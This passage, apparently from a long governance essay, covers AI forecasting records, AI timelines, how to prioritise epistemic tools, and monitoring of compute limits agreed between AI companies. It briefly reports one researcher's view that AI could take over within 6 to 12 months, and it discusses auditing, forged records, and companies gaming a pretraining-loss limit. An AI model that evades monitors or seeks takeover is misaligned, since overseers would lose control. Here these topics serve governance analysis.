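| Best score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
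| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Yearly revenue of the largest AI company | AI 2027: $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

Todd's forecasts for the two tests were higher than most people's, and still much too low.

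The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey whose forecasts about longer tasks soon looked too low. When the survey opened on 20 April, the best AI could complete software tasks that take a skilled person 1.5 hours, with an 80% success rate. The median superforecaster expected this to reach 3.5 hours by the end of the year, and the median expert expected 3.4. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, testers published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. A company that wanted better safeguards before AI could do three-hour tasks might have planned on several months, but the result was published less than three weeks after the survey opened.

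The most striking miss was the one Alexander reported. In summer 2026, forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem that year. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that OpenAI solved one in September by showing that the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can sometimes "blow up". Todd had given a 7% chance of AI solving one by the end of 2027. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve an open problem of this kind was about 2054.

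A single miss doesn't prove that a forecaster is bad, because events with a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty. It is still evidence, and it favors a forecaster who said 50% over one who said 5% by a factor of ten. The large number of errors in the same direction is stronger evidence. But nearly all of the errors depended on whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would continue, so they aren't independent and may amount to one or two big mistakes that affected many answers.

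Todd's second reason for his errors is that he hadn't fully appreciated that on many benchmarks a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%. Suppose a score has risen from 2% to 4% in a year. Someone who expects another 2 points every year will predict 10% three years later, while someone who expects it to keep doubling will predict 32%. By the end of 2025 Todd had corrected for this and for the faster trend, and he says his forecasts were more accurate after that.

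Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, checked a survey of predictions for 2025 and found that the median answer was mostly close. For example, the forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The exception was a hacking test called Cybench, where the forecast was 20 points too low. The result on OSWorld, a computer-use test, was also higher than Epoch AI first reported, at 72.6% against a forecast of 60%. The record for 2025 is therefore better than Todd's headline suggests, at least for this group, though the largest miss was on hacking, one of the more dangerous skills.

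AI 2027 overestimated how fast capabilities would advance, though it greatly underestimated revenue. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that the progress they could measure had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and in July they raised this estimate to about 75%. Someone who responded to the superforecasters' underestimates by always believing the fastest scenario would also have been wrong.

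The panel's forecasts have moved in the direction of its errors. The panel rates the impact it expects AI to have by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 7 is comparable to credit cards and 8 to electricity. Over nine months, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89, and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06.

Forecasts of whether people will misuse a model and whether its safeguards will work may matter more for AI risk than forecasts of benchmark scores, because a company needs to know both when deciding on a release. Forecasters have a much shorter record on those questions. They have underestimated how quickly capabilities would improve, but that doesn't show whether they will overestimate or underestimate harm. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected that AI wouldn't have large effects on economic output and employment by now, so they may be better at predicting how quickly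 society changes than what AI can do.

### A treaty with a 1% chance

Alexander's questions about the treaty show how hard it is to act on an unwelcome forecast. He set aside the two systems' answers of 1% and 2.2%, partly because AI experts, including people in his own movement, have predicted the course of AI better than superforecasters have.

Todd's scores support him on that point, but whether governments sign a treaty is mainly a question about diplomacy, and superforecasters earned their reputation on questions about governments. The experts' better record on AI might still matter indirectly, because if AI is advancing faster than the forecasting systems expect, governments may become frightened enough to sign a treaty that looks very unlikely today.

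Even if the forecasts are right, they don't show that the campaign is a waste of money. A campaigner needs to know how much the campaign would raise the chance of a treaty. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a treaty would cut the risk of catastrophe by 5 percentage points, and a new safety standard for companies would cut it by 0.5 points:

| Campaign | Chance without it | Chance with it | Expected cut in risk |
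|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | 1% | 3% | 0.02 × 5 = 0.1 points |
| Safety standard | 30% | 45% | 0.15 × 0.5 = 0.075 points |

The treaty campaign has a slightly higher expected benefit here, although it will almost certainly fail. If it raised the chance of a treaty only to 1.5%, the expected cut in risk would fall to 0.025 points and the standard would be the better choice. Choosing between them therefore requires a causal forecast of how much the campaign would raise that chance, and there is little evidence yet that AI systems make good causal forecasts.

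A forecast can also affect what it predicts. Harford notes that predictions are often attempts to shape the future. Officials who read that a treaty has a 1% chance may decide not to waste their time on it, which would help make the forecast come true.

There can be good reasons to overrule a forecast, but someone who looks for them only after seeing a disappointing number will usually find some. Alexander could have avoided this by deciding beforehand which kinds of question he would trust the systems on. Any exclusion for treaties would then have applied even if the answer had been an encouraging 40%.

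### Companies, governments or everyone

Finnveden would most like to see these tools used inside AI companies, because the companies will have the strongest models first and their decisions are among those he most wants to be well informed. Developers also make better tools when they work closely with users, and outside projects may not be able to keep up once companies' internal models are much better than the ones they release. In Forethought's 2024 essay, he worried that the technology wasn't good enough yet. That worry is weaker now for ordinary forecasts, though it still applies to forecasts of AI progress.

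However, a company can ignore or hide an unwelcome answer. Harford is also uneasy about powerful companies controlling the prediction systems. As a safeguard, an outside group can ask similar questions and publish the answers. For example, METR (2025) worked with the Forecasting Research Institute on a small study of what might happen if AI sped up AI research. The study was meant to show how to interpret tests of AI's ability to do this, and where experts disagree most. Such a study can't force a company to act, but it makes it harder for the company to claim that nobody saw the danger.

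Governments are slower to adopt these tools. Finnveden expected more friction there and suggested improving the tools elsewhere first, though he held this view only weakly. Practitioners' experience supports him. The founder of the forecasting companies says that getting a meeting with the right US officials takes introductions from their former colleagues, and that getting a contract can then take months or prove impossible. The UK government and US intelligence have both closed their internal forecasting markets. Officials might adopt a research synthesis tool more readily, because it produces a written briefing, which they already know how to use. It could also help them work out which risks to ask about.

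Tools for the public are the easiest to provide. In July, anyone could sign up to FutureSearch and get $20 of free credit, enough for about four questions, while Preseen had a waiting list. But Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten is pessimistic about their effect on politics. He often sees clever people post false claims that the chatbot on their phone could have corrected in a moment. He thinks AI might win more trust for expert judgement if it makes very good predictions over many years. That is probably too slow for the decisions described here.

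Public tools could still help by informing people outside companies, which internal tools can't do. In the release example, a company that knows there is a 5% chance of an accident goes ahead because other people would suffer most of the losses. If those people knew about the risk, they would have a reason to demand a law or a delay.

Funders may be the easiest people to persuade. Alexander says it is hard to get politicians to take forecasts seriously, but easy to get effective altruists and the related rationalist community to do so, and both groups are heavily involved in AI safety. Good automated forecasts of AI could therefore influence grants and policy work quickly. The former Treasury adviser is less hopeful, having seen organisations in the same movement ignore forecasts in their own decisions. A funder could test this by publishing a forecast for each large AI safety grant, along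 with a rule for how the forecast will affect the award. Within two or three years, outsiders could see whether the forecasts had changed any grants and whether those grants had turned out better.

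## How AI timelines change the order

If powerful AI (AI that matches or surpasses people at most intellectual work) arrives soon, an experiment that takes two or three years, such as checking whether forecasts improve a funder's grants, may finish too late to matter. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows AI down. A company would rather have this AI alone than the world's best human researchers without AI. But if powerful AI is ten years away, there is time to run several multi-year experiments and to develop tools that don't work yet.

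The speed of the takeoff matters as well as its date. In the AI 2027 scenario, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence within a year. Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated that at 65% of the scenario's pace, this would last from late 2027 to mid-2029. Takeoff speed determines whether people have months or years to respond, and either a fast or a slow takeoff could follow a short or a long timeline.

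### How much time is left?

The main new evidence for a short timeline is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that AI progress at Anthropic was about twice its historical rate, and Lifland and colleagues add that METR wouldn't be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current speed-up. Outsiders can't check the estimate because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative.

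Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what a doubling would mean for the researchers:

1. AI improves through more computing power and better algorithms. If computing power grows at its usual rate, algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast as before to double the overall pace.
2. Better algorithms require both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, the speed-up in researchers' work is the square of the speed-up in algorithms, so between 4 and 9 times.
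3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the figure today may be about 10.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12-fold. If better AI keeps speeding up research, a simple extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year, though Cotra calls this naive and the tenfold figure very uncertain.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that such forecasts rely too much on benchmarks. Companies' records of how their own staff use AI show it completing much shorter tasks than benchmarks suggest. At an 80% success rate, extrapolations from METR's tests give task lengths 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

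*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects other reactions to METR's assessment. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz also found many sceptics.

Past forecasts are a reason not to dismiss the short timelines. According to Todd, someone would have predicted AI progress well over the past year and a half by assuming that whatever AI company leaders promised within six months would take six to 18 months. But a twofold speed-up at one company, estimated from secret evidence, isn't enough to rule out a ten-year timeline.

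### What a six-month delay costs

Kinniment and colleagues estimate that AI time horizons double about every 3.6 months. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. The growth over any period is:

growth = 2^(months ÷ 3.6)

In six months, the length of task AI can do grows by a factor of 2^1.67, or about 3.2. Suppose two companies want agreed limits in force before AI can do 20-hour tasks (half a working week). If the negotiation tool they need arrives six months late, AI will already be able to do tasks of about 63 hours. If it arrives a year late, AI will be able to do tasks ten times as long as the original 20 hours.

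This growth rate seems fairly reliable. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. With a change of that size, time horizons would still grow by a factor of between 2.9 and 3.6 in six months. The horizons are less certain than the growth rate, because a systematic error in the human completion times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way. The 20 hours in the example could be as low as 9 or as high as 46.

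AI may change real work more slowly than benchmark scores rise. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so at METR's pace OpenAI's staff would get the benchmark's results about 18 months late. Naam says the gap is growing. If he is right, what AI does for its users would change less than threefold during a six-month delay.

### The case for waiting

A tool built on next year's model will probably be better than one built on this year's. General models also learn to do things they once needed specialised tools for, so work on those tools today may soon be useless.

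Forecasting provides the best evidence. In the autumn 2025 tournament described in *AI forecasting in 2026*, the five best bots with scaffolds beat the same models without them by 5 to 11 points per question. Ordinary models were gaining about 0.9 points a month, so the scaffolds were worth about nine months of progress, with a range of 6 to 12. Alexander put the lead at nine to twelve months on Astral Codex Ten in July and at about six in November, which suggests that it is shrinking. But both estimates are rough judgements, and the tournament figure is too imprecise to rule out a constant lead. Even if the lead is twelve months, a chatbot would match today's best forecaster by late 2027.

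Scaffolds can also be quick to rebuild. The developers' scores in that tournament had almost no correlation with the time they spent (r = 0.08). Some of the ten best bots took less than 40 hours to build, while others took more than four months of full-time work. Someone who waits for a better model may therefore need only a week or two to catch up with a team that started much earlier.

But scaffolding still matters when new models come out. Metaculus' *FutureEval forecasting bot maker survey* covered 39 developers, most of whom used a leading model. Once everyone used one, the choice of scaffold made a much larger difference to the results. A team that keeps rebuilding its scaffold could therefore stay ahead of ordinary chatbots, even though each version soon becomes obsolete. Alexander still expects the large AI companies to copy the start-ups, which have little to protect them.

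Automated research strengthens the argument for waiting. At Cotra's tenfold speed, a year of development would take about five weeks. Forethought expects that anyone willing to spend enough on computing power will be able to build strong tools quickly. A philanthropist might then do better to save money now and buy computing power later. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt accept that waiting can be sensible when someone will soon be able to do the work cheaply, because waiting frees people to do other things.

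However, the tenfold figure applies to Anthropic's researchers, who have the company's internal models and plenty of computing power. A small non-profit would probably get a much smaller speed-up. A funder who waits may therefore depend on AI companies to build the tools, and those companies could instead use the computing power to improve their next model. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt suggest persuading company leaders and governments in advance to reserve some computing power for the most important tools.

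### Why waiting can still be too slow

The main reply is that people need the tools before or during the dangerous period, and faster programming won't make them trust a tool any sooner. Suppose a tool takes 12 months to develop today, and officials need another 12 months of using it before they rely on it for serious decisions. These invented figures give three plans:

| Plan | First usable version | Officials rely on it |
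|---|---|---|
| Spend a year building the full version | Month 12 | Month 24 |
| Wait a year, then build it ten times faster | Month 13 | Month 25 |
| Release a simple version soon and improve it in use | Month 2 | Month 14 |

Waiting a year delays the tool by only one month compared with building the full version now, so supporters of waiting are right to doubt long development projects. The simple version is still much better than either option, and it is the only one that helps if the crucial decision falls in month 18.

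The third plan assumes that a simple version won't put officials off using it. A forecasting tool that made one embarrassing mistake in its first month might take longer to win them over than a polished one released later. A mediocre early tool could also cause trust lock-in, so early releases make the most sense where users can see a record of the tool's mistakes.

### Two tests of durability

In his 2024 essay for Forethought, Finnveden expects that much of the work that improves tools in the short run will be irrelevant after a couple of years. He suggests two tests for finding work that will last.

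The first test is whether a project relies on computation instead of hand-coded human knowledge. It follows from what AI researchers call the bitter lesson, which is that methods that make good use of growing computing power tend to overtake methods based on people's expertise. A forecasting scaffold with a fixed list of steps fails the test because a better model can choose its own steps. A system that writes and settles its own practice questions passes because more computing power produces more practice.

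The second test is whether industry will do the same work better. AI companies have strong incentives to make agents that work for longer and use ordinary software. A charity that builds a slightly better web-browsing agent for fact-checking will probably lose its advantage when the next general model comes out.

One project that passes both tests is training models on text in date order, so that researchers can stop training at any year and have the model forecast what came next. A developer has to commit to this before a large training run begins, and won't risk an expensive run without smaller trials showing that date order doesn't make the model worse. A funder could pay for those trials now. Researchers would need to work out how to date old web pages reliably. They would also need to handle repeated training on the same text, which is awkward if the model should finish each year before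 starting the next.

Finnveden sees some value even in projects that fail the tests. Their builders gain skills they can use on later models, and an impressive demonstration may persuade a company to invest. The tests also matter less if AI timelines are short, because a scaffold that is useful for 18 months covers most of a two-year timeline but less than a sixth of a ten-year one.

The first test is aimed at rules people write into a program, so it doesn't rule out collecting human judgements, which can help train or check a system that learns for itself. The main difficulty is that human judgement, as Forethought points out, becomes disproportionately expensive as AI takes over the rest of the work. It therefore makes sense to save people's time for the checks that nothing else can do.

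### What becomes scarce when building is cheap

Once AI does most of the design, programming and experiments, or greatly speeds up the people who do them, a tool's quality depends mainly on the three inputs that Forethought expects to remain scarce: computing power, trust and ground truth. In the earlier example, earning trust takes 12 of the 24 months when people build the tool at today's speed, and 12 of the 13 months when development takes one month.

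Extending Forethought's reasoning to all six tools suggests what to start now:

| Tool | Likely bottleneck | Work to start now |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | Computing power, and known answers for long-range questions | Trials of models trained only on old text |
| Research synthesis | Known answers where there are no clinical trials | Expert reviews of policy evidence, for use as tests |
| Fact-checking | Trust | Open records of verdicts and errors, on sites people already use |
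| Argument mapping | Ground truth | Recordings of how good researchers reason, and new training methods |
| Negotiation support | Trust from both sides | Use by human mediators in minor disputes |
| Consensus-finding | Trust from the public and from officials | Regular consultations that officials have to answer |

Extra computing power helps forecasting most because forecasts have reliable scores. Without such a score, it could worsen epistemic misalignment in argument mapping.

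The training methods in the argument-mapping row include self-play, in which AI systems improve by practising against each other. Forethought wants researchers to start looking early for a form of self-play that rewards the truth, because models may be able to learn a lot from it before they can invent it themselves.

AI may also improve at hard-to-check work without special help. Newsroom America reports that newer models such as Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". This somewhat strengthens the case for waiting to accelerate argument mapping, although METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish.

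### Which tools come first in each situation

If powerful AI arrives **within two years**, the best candidates are tools that already work and have users. Forecasting comes first, though the useful work is getting AI companies and funders to consult forecasters, since accuracy will improve anyway. Fact-checking is a good candidate if it builds on a system with an audience, such as Community Notes, because a new checker would have to find its own. Research synthesis tools are ready too, but companies are already selling them. Argument mapping ranks lower because the software still does badly on long texts.

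Negotiation support is the hardest case, since a short timeline makes a deal between rivals more urgent but leaves little time to test an AI mediator. An untested AI mediator could still suggest package deals to human mediators whom both sides already trust. Consensus-finding tools can collect opinions quickly, as they did in the month-long exercise in Kentucky, but governments usually take much longer to act on those opinions.

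With **ten years**, the order nearly reverses. Chatbots will have overtaken today's forecasting scaffolds well before then. Researchers will have time to find out which argument maps make people more accurate, and mediators can try negotiation tools in many small disputes before anyone uses them for a treaty. Fact-checking and consensus-finding also benefit, because both need institutions that take years to build, such as independent auditors and public offices that know how to run a consultation. Long-range forecasting would still deserve funding. People could score today's five-year forecasts halfway through the decade, which would provide some of the first good evidence on accuracy at that range.

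A **fast takeoff**, whenever it starts, favours tools that people already trust. Forecasts take minutes, so they can keep up with events, although forecasters have a poor record on AI progress. Negotiation and consensus-finding would mostly have to happen in advance. Companies could agree on limits that take effect when a model passes a certain test, and a government could ask the public which warning signs would justify a halt. Waiting makes most sense in a **slow takeoff**, because AI could build much better argument mappers and mediators while people still had years to test them.

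Nobody knows which of these situations is coming, so it also matters which work can wait. Suppose a funder can afford one project now and another in two years. One project would get officials to use an existing forecaster regularly, and the other would collect a dataset of wise decisions for training later tools. Using invented values for a ten-year timeline, the dataset is worth 12 units if work on it starts now and 9 if it starts in two years.

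| Order | Value if powerful AI comes within two years | Value if it takes ten |
|---|---|---|
| Forecaster first, dataset later | 10 | 2 + 9 = 11 |
| Dataset first, forecaster later | 1 | 12 + 2 = 14 |

The funder should start with the forecaster if the chance of the short timeline is above 25%. If the funder could only do one project, that threshold would be about 53%. Being able to switch later therefore favours the urgent work, even for someone who thinks the longer timeline is more likely. But if a two-year delay cut the dataset's value to 6, the threshold would rise from 25% to 40%. This could happen if the experienced people whose judgements the funder wanted had retired by then, or had come to rely on AI for their decisions.

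## Which tools depend on which

The funder in the last example could start with either project because neither needed the other. Many of the tools, though, depend on others. A forecaster needs evidence, and a negotiator needs to know what a deal would achieve. Ranking the tools one at a time can therefore give the wrong order.

### Inputs, trust and complements

A tool can depend on another in three ways:

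- **Input:** it uses what the other tool produces. For example, a forecaster may take its base rates from a research synthesis. Without the synthesis tool, someone can still look up the base rates by hand, so the forecaster works, but more slowly or less accurately.
- **Trust:** the other tool's record makes people willing to use it. An official who has watched a company's forecasts come true may try the same company's argument mapper. Without that record the mapper would be just as good, but the official might never open it.
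- **Complement:** it is nearly useless alone. A mediator may find a deal that two rivals both prefer to racing, but they won't sign it if neither can tell whether the other is cheating.

Of the ways one tool can depend on another, only the need for a complement comes close to determining the order in which to build them, because people can supply a missing input themselves and a respected institution can give a new tool some credibility.

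| Link | What the second tool gets | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Source checking → research synthesis | Which studies and claims to rely on | Input |
| Research synthesis → forecasting | Base rates | Input |
| Research synthesis → argument mapping | Evidence for and against each premise | Input |
| Argument mapping → forecasting | Cruxes, which are questions worth forecasting | Input |
| Forecasting → negotiation support | What would probably happen with and without a deal | Input |
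| Fact-checking → consensus-finding | Facts that participants need before giving opinions | Input |
| Consensus-finding → negotiation support | Terms the public would accept | Input |
| Forecasting → the same builder's other tools | A scored record | Trust |
| Monitoring → negotiation support | Assurance that the other side is complying | Complement |

Some links could also run in both directions. Forethought suggests that better forecasts would make simulated scenarios more realistic, and that forecasters could use scenarios to think through unfamiliar situations. It also wants tools that analyse the motives of companies and governments to turn their theories into predictions, which would give the tools a score they otherwise lack. But two-way links can produce circular sourcing, for example if a synthesis cites a forecast that relied on an earlier version of itself.

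### Monitoring a deal without giving away secrets

None of the six tools checks whether people keep an agreement. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* argues that many deals can't be made because they are too hard to monitor. Secrecy often makes monitoring hard. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that Soviet objections to on-site inspections held up arms control during the Cold War. In the 1990s, the US drug industry lobbied against a system for verifying the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared losing trade secrets.

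Structured transparency is a way around this. In arms control, it means sharing only the information that shows compliance. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (2020) defines it more generally, as rules set in advance about who can know what and when, and what they can do with it.

A US-Soviet treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the SS-20 but allowed the SS-25, which looked identical from the outside. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), experts built a device that let nuclear inspectors tell the two missiles apart by measuring neutrons, with little disruption to the site. The paper adds that AI has no equivalent measurement for spotting harm in advance.

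An AI auditor might be able to do something similar with company records. In Forethought's sketch, companies A and B jointly hire the auditor and agree on the questions it will answer. The auditor reads all of A's data and asks for anything that seems missing. It then reports its answers to both companies, along with how good its access was and whether anyone tried to mislead it. After that, A's data is deleted from the auditor's servers.

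A could feed the auditor forged records, and B would have to trust that the software is neutral. Forethought therefore considers the most useful versions technically difficult and suggests practising on legal and financial audits. It also doubts that commercial demand will be enough, because the tools may need large upfront investments and their benefits are widely spread.

Verifying limits on AI training mostly means monitoring computing power. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) examines how to locate chips, check that known chips aren't doing a large training run, and confirm that test results are genuine. A draft treaty in MIRI's *Summary* (2026) would require monitoring of training runs above 10²² operations and ban those above 10²⁴.

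Lifland (2026) points out in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that auditors have to check both that the chips they can see are doing what the company says and that the company has no others. Otherwise it could use hidden chips to break nearly any limit.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, give a more detailed plan. A company would log every job on its chips, classify each one by whether it makes AI more capable, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, for an outside auditor to verify. They admit that the basic version isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to cheat. They think extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6 percentage points, a company that reported using 15% of its computing power to improve AI might really be using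 21%.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspections as ready to use, though they take a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. In *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026), David (in Somerville), who says he isn't an expert, thinks a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down, because inspectors and satellites can't tell what running chips are doing. Better monitoring would let the data centres reopen for permitted work. So a crude agreement may be possible without new tools, but it would be much more expensive and probably harder to negotiate.

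### Two companies consider a limit on training

In September 2026, the four biggest AI companies all endorsed, within nine hours of one another, a slower pace of development (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, note that the proposals depend on the companies cooperating and, to some extent, on regulation. It also wasn't clear what they had endorsed. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that no one knows what "pacing" AI means or how to do it.

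In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, as described in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning, and lower is better. Companies wouldn't cross a limit until they had reached a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve and discussing the measure's drawbacks.

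Suppose two companies use the whole chain of tools to decide whether to agree on such a limit:

1. **Source checking** tests the claim that loss measures capability. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives a counterexample: OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had nearly equal pretraining losses, yet o3 scored 149 for capability and GPT-4o only 127. Reinforcement learning accounted for much of the difference.
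2. **Research synthesis** puts this together with other evidence. For example, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, warn that companies could game the measure. They point out that a model could be extremely capable without using the letter Z. It would predict ordinary text badly, so it would look weaker than it was.
3. **Argument mapping** sets out the alternatives and finds the crux, which is probably whether companies would respond to the limit by doing more reinforcement learning. The LessWrong users elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, discuss two other limits. One caps the share of computing power that goes into making AI more capable. The other makes a company use older models for its own AI research. They slightly prefer the cap, but think the choice is close.
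4. **Forecasting** estimates what each limit would achieve. In a blog post about their plan, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. An AI forecaster could provide a second opinion, though conditional forecasts are still a weak point.
5. **Negotiation support** looks for a package that both companies prefer to racing. It might trade a lower cap for a later start, or stricter audits for more exceptions.

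The companies would then need monitoring. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. These evaluators would be a human version of the auditor.

Suppose the source checker misses the counterexample and passes the claim that loss measures capability. The synthesis then treats a limit on loss as a limit on capability. The argument map leaves out reinforcement learning, so nobody asks for a forecast about it, and the forecaster predicts a large slowdown. Each company delays a valuable product in return for the other's promise. Their models go on improving through reinforcement learning, but monitoring doesn't catch the mistake, because the auditor correctly reports that both companies have kept to the limit.

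### How often the whole chain is right

If each of the five steps is right 90% of the time and they fail independently, the chance that all five are right is:

0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59, or 59%

For the whole chain to be right 90% of the time, each step would have to be right about 98% of the time. If human reviewers caught and fixed half of the errors at each step, each step would be right 95% of the time and the whole chain about 77% of the time.

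The steps probably wouldn't fail independently, because several of the tools may run on the same model. In the extreme case, where all five fail on the same 10% of problems, the chain would be right 90% of the time. That is more often than if the failures were independent, but the errors would be harder to notice because each tool's output would agree with the one before it. Using different models for different steps makes it more likely that one will expose another's mistake.

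The calculation also assumes that any error ruins the result, though many errors are harmless. But 90% may be too high for some steps, given how often the AI systems that Jung and colleagues tested contradicted the Cochrane reviews.

Within a single decision, early steps matter no more than later ones. Raising any one step from 90% to 99% raises the chain's success rate to 65%. Early steps matter more when many decisions reuse the same work, because a bad source check could then spoil a hundred forecasts, while a bad mediator would still spoil only one deal.

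### Which links people have tested

Some evidence suggests that better information improves forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's baseline models did much better with the market price than without it, but a market price is already a forecast, so this is weak evidence about how much a research synthesis would help. Murphy's running note of the evidence helped some models but not all. A more direct test would be to give the same forecaster a careful synthesis for some questions and a sloppy one for others. It would cost little and produce results within months.

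Sharing reasoning has had mixed results. A chatbot that disagrees with people can improve their predictions, but eight weeks of debate hardly changed what either side thought about AI risk. The debate did show that cruxes, the points that could change someone's mind, can be turned into questions for forecasters. However, answering even one of the best questions was expected to close very little of the gap between the two sides.

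A good record makes people trust that adviser more. In Jones and colleagues' experiment, people accepted a wrong answer far more often if they knew the adviser's earlier answers had been right. We don't know whether trust in a forecaster would carry over to a different tool. If it does, people could trust a tool that doesn't deserve it.

Forecasts could plausibly lead to better deals, but this has not been established. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt hope that trusted forecasts could align what rivals expect, though the negotiation experiments described earlier didn't give anyone a forecast. There is stronger evidence from arms control that monitoring makes agreements workable, but that monitoring relied on neutron detectors and human inspectors, and AI auditors are still mostly a rough proposal.

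### Three places to start

Some people would build the **foundations first**, meaning tools that check claims and trace them to their sources. Nearly every other tool could use their output, including the auditor at the end of the chain. Forethought says AI systems can't yet handle conflicting digital evidence about real-world events, which they would need to do to settle a dispute over a broken agreement. But even good foundational tools don't ensure that anyone will build other tools that use them, and for a single important decision, a few experts can check the sources by hand.

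Others would build a track record first, starting with forecasting. Forecasting scores take time to accumulate, and more money can't produce a five-year record in one year. Forethought recommends building components and a track record now for tools that will need to be very good before many people want them. This plan depends on trust in one tool carrying over to others, which nobody has tested.

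The third approach starts from the **end need**, here an agreement to slow down. There is demand for it. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) quotes an open letter in which more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support work on tools for pacing AI. Starting from a real negotiation also shows which inputs matter, so nobody spends a year on a synthesis that the negotiators don't need. The risk is a deal that rests on a false premise, like the limit on loss.

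For agreements about AI, it seems best to start from the final need and work backwards, because people can do most of the earlier steps. Human experts can check sources, summarise evidence and make forecasts, though slowly, but they can't continuously monitor thousands of chips without seeing a company's secrets. Without monitoring, improving the other steps from 90% to 99% won't persuade a suspicious rival to sign. Monitoring also seems neglected. *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) describes the engineers working on the technology as a small group.

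A funder whose goal is better public debate or medical guidelines has little reason to fund monitoring and more reason to fund foundations. For AI agreements, a first trial of monitoring could be very small. Two companies could each agree to publish one figure, such as the share of computing power they spend on safety research, and hire the same auditor to confirm it. This would test whether the auditor could check the figures without exposing anything else, before a real limit depended on such an audit.
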